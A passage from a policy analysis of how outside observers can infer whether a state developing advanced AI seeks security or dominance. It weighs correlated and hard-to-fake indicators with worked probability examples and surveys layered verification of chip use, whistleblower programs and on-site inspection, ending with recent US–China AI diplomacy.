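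Reassuring evidence can also have a common cause. Before a summit, one instruction from a leader's office could produce a statement of principles, a joint research center and a tour of a safety lab. CSET notes that compatible messages from government and company leaders can make commitments more credible. That holds if the companies are free to disagree, but if officials told them what to say, all the messages should count as a single piece of evidence.

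Analysts can also mistake one source for several. Much of the coverage of Beijing Military City in early 2025 drew on the same *Financial Times* report, so five articles about it were not necessarily five independent sources.

### Combinations that are costly to fake together

Sometimes two indicators are stronger evidence together than their separate ratios suggest, because each makes the other harder to evade. Computing abroad is a weak guarantee if the state may have secret chips at home, and a full account of chips at home is weak evidence of peaceful aims if the state can use all of them for war. A state that accepted both would have much of its computing under foreign control and little chance of replacing it secretly.

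Suppose 30% of security-seeking states and 20% of dominance-seeking states would keep a large share of their chips abroad, a ratio of 1.5. Suppose 40% and 20% would accept outside accounting of their chips at home, a ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios for a state that does both gives 3, which would raise the probability that it seeks security from 50% to 75%. But most dominance-seeking states that kept a large share of their chips abroad would be relying on hidden ones at home, so few would accept the accounting. If 15% of security-seeking states and 2% of dominance-seeking states would accept both, the true ratio is 7.5, and the probability should rise to 88%.

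A veto held by every capable lab would be harder to fake if researchers were also free to resign and speak. To fake the veto, the state would need a secret copy of a model and people to adapt it for the army. Those people would know the veto was false, and any of them could resign and reveal it. To keep them quiet, the state would have to restrict their travel or speech, which outsiders might notice.

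Published principles, a safety budget and a few foreign scientists are much easier to fake, even as a set. One ministry could arrange all three without interfering with work at another site. A fourth indicator of the same kind would add little evidence of the state's aims.

Peaceful states will rarely adopt the hardest-to-fake combinations either, because they would have to give up secrecy, freedom of action or both. In the example, 85% of security-seeking states and 98% of dominance-seeking states would lack the pair, so its absence should lower the probability that a state seeks security only slightly, from 50% to 46%.

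### What outside inspection adds

Inspection makes staging riskier. In the example of foreign scientists in a showpiece lab, the possibility of faking meant that seeing them raised an analyst's confidence that a state sought security from 50% to only 59%. If inspectors exposed four out of five staged displays, the share of dominance-seeking states that passed would fall from 55% to 19%, and the same observation would raise the analyst's confidence to 81%.

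For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divides inspection into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state uses the chips it has declared in the way it claims, and that it has no undeclared chips. The paper describes six layers of checks that could do this:

- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
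- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary national intelligence

Satellite images only supplement these layers. According to the paper, the layers are largely independent, which matters for the same reason it does with indicators. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the cluster would escape all three only 12.5% of the time, but it might escape half the time if one corrupt official could defeat all three at once.

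The checks that rely on people could start soonest. According to the paper, a state could probably evade the chip features and monitoring devices until engineers make substantial progress on them. Brundage proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose a secret data center or a lab that showed auditors the wrong model.

The value of insider reports depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each insider had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 10 insiders would have about a 10% chance of exposure that year, and one with 100 would have about a 63% chance. In a police state, each insider's chance of reporting could be far lower, as the long silence of Biopreparat's large staff suggests.

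This kind of inspection would miss some of the work that matters most for reading a state's aims. The paper limits inspection to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller ones. An army can adapt an existing model with much less computing, so its version could escape inspection. Inspectors might then correctly certify that a state had trained no forbidden model while its army prepared a permitted one for an attack. The paper acknowledges a related limit, which is that someone still has to show that a technical rule addresses the danger it is meant to prevent.

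Inspection would help most against reversal if it continued after the first visit. Inspectors who had confirmed that a data center served commercial customers could then notice if the army started using it. Their warning would be useful only if it left rivals time to respond, so monthly visits would be little help against a change that takes three days.

A refusal to admit inspectors is easier to interpret if the state has already agreed to admit them. The paper suggests that states could presume a violation when another state stops cooperating, as they sometimes do with nuclear agreements. Without a prior agreement, the refusal might only reflect fears like those that led Iraq to obstruct inspectors when it had almost no weapons left.

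The United States and China have not announced anything close to this. On November 10, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither this exchange nor the planned incident channel would let either country check the other's claims. Nine days later, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

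Governments can test inspection methods before they agree on any limits. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of estimating a bomb's yield, and two years later both countries ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Brundage cites the experiment as a model for AI and would begin with commercial systems, since armies will be slower to let a rival test theirs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the United States set up a project at a national laboratory to develop monitoring hardware and test on-site inspection and remote sensing. The United States could start that work without China's consent.
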